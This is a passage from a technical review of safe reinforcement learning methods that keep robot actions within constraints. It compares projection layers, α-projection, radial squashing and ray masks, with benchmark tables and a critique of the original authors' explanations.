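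Over ten seeds, FlowPG earned higher returns than NFWPO on the arm and in bike sharing, and similar returns on the three running robots. Its actions broke the constraints least often on every task except Walker2d. On the arm and HalfCheetah, the number of violations fell by a factor of about ten. FlowPG also trained two to three times faster than NFWPO.

DDPG with a projection step trained even faster but got less reward. Brahmanage and colleagues attribute the lower reward to the zero-gradient effect, but they don't mention a gradient through the projection when they describe this baseline. Evaluating the critic at unsafe proposed actions is therefore at least as likely a cause.

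### The 2023 benchmark

In 2023, Kasaura and colleagues published the first broad comparison of these methods, with 13 algorithms and four simulated robots. The robots were the two-joint arm, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, and the constraints were as follows:

- a limit on the arm's squared torques, either fixed or dependent on the elbow angle
- a cap on total power, where power is torque times joint speed
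- a cap on positive power, which counts only the joints where the motor adds energy
- for HalfCheetah, a cap on the power of two joints, weighted by the angles of the legs
- for Hopper and Walker2d, a cap on total power together with a limit on squared torques weighted by joint angle

Each algorithm ran with ten seeds, for 300,000 steps on the arm and a million on the other robots. The scores are average rewards over 50 episodes, using the best version of the policy from each run. A policy that later collapsed could therefore still score well. The first table covers seven of the TD3 versions. A dash means that the software couldn't handle the constraint or was too slow at the usual batch size. The last three rows repeat earlier settings with a batch size of 16, which made the differentiable projection practical to run.

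| Setting | Projection in environment | Same, with penalty | Differentiable projection | Same, with penalty | NFWPO | α-projection | Radial squashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, no added limit | 17.57 | 17.57 | 17.57 | 17.57 | 18.47 | 17.40 | 17.34 |
| Arm, fixed torque limit | 17.81 | 19.70 | 19.12 | 19.15 | 19.70 | 18.46 | 18.76 |
| Arm, power ≤ 0.3 | 18.17 | 18.19 | 17.72 | 18.55 | 18.86 | 18.20 | 17.88 |
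| Arm, power ≤ 1 | 17.32 | 17.76 | 18.01 | 17.80 | 18.70 | 17.52 | 17.98 |
| Arm, power ≤ 3 | 17.32 | 17.15 | 16.48 | 16.42 | 18.44 | 17.07 | 16.40 |
| Arm, positive power ≤ 1 | 17.58 | 17.82 | 17.54 | 17.73 | 18.53 | 17.89 | 17.48 |
| Arm, angle-dependent torque limit | 15.95 | 18.53 | – | – | 17.97 | 18.34 | 17.79 |
| HalfCheetah, power ≤ 20 | 8,255 | 8,475 | – | – | 6,213 | 9,165 | 8,736 |
| HalfCheetah, weighted power ≤ 5 | 9,780 | 10,003 | – | – | 7,166 | 9,898 | 9,515 |
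| Hopper, positive power ≤ 10 | 3,354 | 3,295 | – | – | 3,309 | 3,265 | 3,305 |
| Hopper, two limits | 3,179 | 3,261 | – | – | 1,785 | 3,260 | 3,251 |
| Walker2d, positive power ≤ 10 | 4,460 | 4,898 | – | – | 4,454 | 4,071 | 4,341 |
| Walker2d, two limits | 3,959 | 4,102 | – | – | 3,408 | 3,377 | 3,467 |
| HalfCheetah, power ≤ 20, batch 16 | 5,826 | 6,787 | 7,053 | 7,306 | 5,984 | 7,245 | 7,387 |
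| Hopper, positive power ≤ 10, batch 16 | 3,193 | 3,247 | 3,154 | 3,290 | 3,041 | 3,262 | 3,221 |
| Walker2d, positive power ≤ 10, batch 16 | 3,409 | 3,767 | 2,837 | 3,292 | 3,644 | 3,483 | 4,013 |

The second table covers the hybrid design with TD3 and the four versions based on SAC.

| Setting | Hybrid | Hybrid, with penalty | SAC, projection in environment | Same, with penalty | SAC, α-projection | SAC, radial squashing |
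|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, no added limit | 17.57 | 17.57 | 18.61 | 18.61 | 15.01 | 18.47 |
| Arm, fixed torque limit | −4.65 | 9.90 | 18.84 | 19.45 | 18.97 | 15.69 |
| Arm, power ≤ 0.3 | 17.32 | 18.74 | 18.78 | 15.82 | 18.58 | 19.11 |
| Arm, power ≤ 1 | 17.44 | 17.78 | 18.30 | 18.37 | 18.29 | 18.82 |
| Arm, power ≤ 3 | 17.59 | 17.14 | 18.51 | 18.41 | 16.90 | 17.51 |
| Arm, positive power ≤ 1 | 17.90 | 17.70 | 18.29 | 18.57 | 16.18 | 18.80 |
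| Arm, angle-dependent torque limit | 0.35 | 18.51 | 18.19 | 18.49 | 14.94 | −2.26 |
| HalfCheetah, power ≤ 20 | 6,062 | 6,759 | 9,448 | 9,973 | 9,646 | 7,904 |
| HalfCheetah, weighted power ≤ 5 | 9,668 | 9,853 | 10,079 | 10,318 | 10,235 | 8,369 |
| Hopper, positive power ≤ 10 | 3,151 | 3,258 | 3,253 | 3,278 | 3,180 | 3,190 |
| Hopper, two limits | 987 | 2,245 | 3,257 | 2,992 | 2,867 | 3,300 |
| Walker2d, positive power ≤ 10 | 1,479 | 4,694 | 4,446 | 4,595 | 4,268 | 4,319 |
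| Walker2d, two limits | 856 | 931 | 3,828 | 4,127 | 4,105 | 3,961 |
| HalfCheetah, power ≤ 20, batch 16 | 4,108 | 5,303 | 8,059 | 7,071 | 7,748 | 7,459 |
| Hopper, positive power ≤ 10, batch 16 | 3,166 | 3,260 | 3,303 | 3,211 | 3,249 | 3,243 |
| Walker2d, positive power ≤ 10, batch 16 | 2,138 | 3,021 | 3,483 | 3,600 | 3,672 | 3,431 |

Kasaura and colleagues concluded that the differentiable projection doesn't beat simply putting the projection in the environment. This is right if the simpler method includes a penalty, since the two then differ by no more than two standard errors in any of the eight comparable settings. When neither method used a penalty, the differentiable projection scored clearly higher in two settings, the arm's fixed torque limit and HalfCheetah with a batch size of 16, and clearly lower in none.

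They also found α-projection and radial squashing competitive. With TD3 this holds in most settings, but on Walker2d with two limits, both methods scored about 500 points below the simple arrangement without a penalty, a gap of at least four standard errors.

The benchmark offers little evidence that a full-rank map improves learning. In the 13 main settings with TD3, results for radial squashing never differed by more than two standard errors from those for α-projection, which loses a direction. Radial squashing was clearly better only on Walker2d with a batch size of 16. Most of these action spaces have several coordinates, so losing one direction may not matter much. Radial squashing also passes on only a weak gradient far from the centre.

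A full-rank map also lets SAC use the determinant of the Jacobian to compute the density in its entropy term. For α-projection, Kasaura and colleagues had to define separate densities for the interior and the boundary, with an arbitrary weight between them.

Even so, SAC with radial squashing did badly under both of the arm's torque limits, and the cause is unresolved. The entropy term may contribute. The fixed limit confines the action to a disc with an area of 0.157, so the policy's entropy can't exceed ln 0.157 ≈ −1.85. Common SAC implementations aim for an entropy of minus the number of action coordinates, which is −2 here. If this one did too, the policy had to spread its actions almost evenly over the disc. But the angle-dependent limit always permits at least as large an area, and SAC did even worse under it.

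Kasaura and colleagues measured run times over the first 1,000 gradient steps on HalfCheetah, with batch sizes of 1, 16 and 100, but published them only as a chart. With TD3, α-projection and radial squashing ran much faster than the differentiable projection. With SAC, the same two methods had "140-150% runtime overheads" compared with the penalised environment version. NFWPO became slow as the batch size grew.

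In later work, Markgraf and colleagues also found that putting the projection in the environment works better when neither arrangement has a penalty. The claim that radial maps require less computation has held up less well, because it depends on how easily the engineer can find a safe centre.

### The 2025 experiment with a differentiable simulator

Walter and colleagues compared ray masks with closest-point projection on pendulum, quadrotor and energy tasks similar to those of Markgraf and colleagues. They used ten seeds and tuned all settings on training runs without a filter.

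Their main algorithm was short-horizon actor-critic (SHAC), which sends the reward's gradient back through a differentiable simulator for a limited number of steps and uses a critic to estimate the return after that. The gradient also passed through the filter. For comparison, they trained PPO and SAC with the filter as part of the environment. The table gives average final returns and, in brackets, how many of the ten runs never converged. The averages exclude those runs, so they overstate the performance of any method that had them.

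| Task | Algorithm | No filter | Closest-point projection | Linear ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | SHAC | −8 (1) | −8 (2) | −8 (0) |
| Pendulum | SAC | −14 (0) | −1,083 (0) | −424 (0) |
| Pendulum | PPO | −596 (0) | −10 (0) | −12 (0) |
| Quadrotor | SHAC | −157 (0) | −333 (0) | −251 (0) |
| Quadrotor | SAC | −1,046 (0) | −338 (0) | −377 (0) |
| Quadrotor | PPO | −1,710 (0) | −402 (0) | −379 (0) |
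| Energy | SHAC | −114,164 (1) | −89,167 (0) | −8,793 (0) |
| Energy | SAC | −5,225 (0) | −150,179 (0) | −1,843 (0) |
| Energy | PPO | −2,739 (2) | −2,293 (3) | −339,006 (0) |

The SHAC results on the quadrotor come closest to a test of the lost gradient, because the best actions there are mostly safe. Projection lowered the return from −157 to −333, and the linear ray mask recovered about half of the difference. The two filters' 95% confidence intervals overlap (−394 to −265 for projection, −307 to −197 for the mask). The mask also took longer to converge, about 67,000 steps compared with 46,000, which fits its weaker gradient.

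Walter and colleagues attribute the increase in stuck runs on the pendulum to projection removing the entire gradient. But two failures in ten runs are weak evidence, because if two of 20 runs failed at random, both would fall in a given group of ten 24% of the time.

SHAC's largest gain is on the energy task, but it probably has little to do with restoring a lost direction. SHAC did even worse there without any filter, when nothing blocked its gradient. Walter and colleagues suspect that the task's noise makes the simulator's gradients unreliable and that a filter stabilises learning by weakening them. They attribute PPO's collapse with the ray mask to slower learning along the ray. The collapse can't be a general effect of the mask, because SAC achieved the best result on this task with it.

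With SHAC, closest-point projection with a distance penalty performed about as well as training without a filter, and had one stuck run on the pendulum instead of two. Adding the penalty to the linear ray mask sped up SHAC's learning on the quadrotor, but it was still slower than without a filter.

Without a penalty, the hyperbolic ray mask produced clearly worse policies than closest-point projection on the two balancing tasks, and one pendulum run got stuck. The likely reason is the mask's slope far outside the safe set. With the penalty, the hyperbolic mask matched the penalised projection on the quadrotor. None of its 30 runs got stuck, though one pendulum run converged very slowly. The linear mask with the penalty also had no stuck runs.

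On the pendulum, SHAC took 5.1 times as long per step with closest-point projection as without a filter, and 9.9 times as long with the ray mask. In the 2023 benchmark, the ray mask was faster than projection. Walter and colleagues had to approximate a safe centre at every step, because their safe action sets came from constraints on the next state. When the centre is already known, the ray mask needs only a linear program, while closest-point projection needs a quadratic program.
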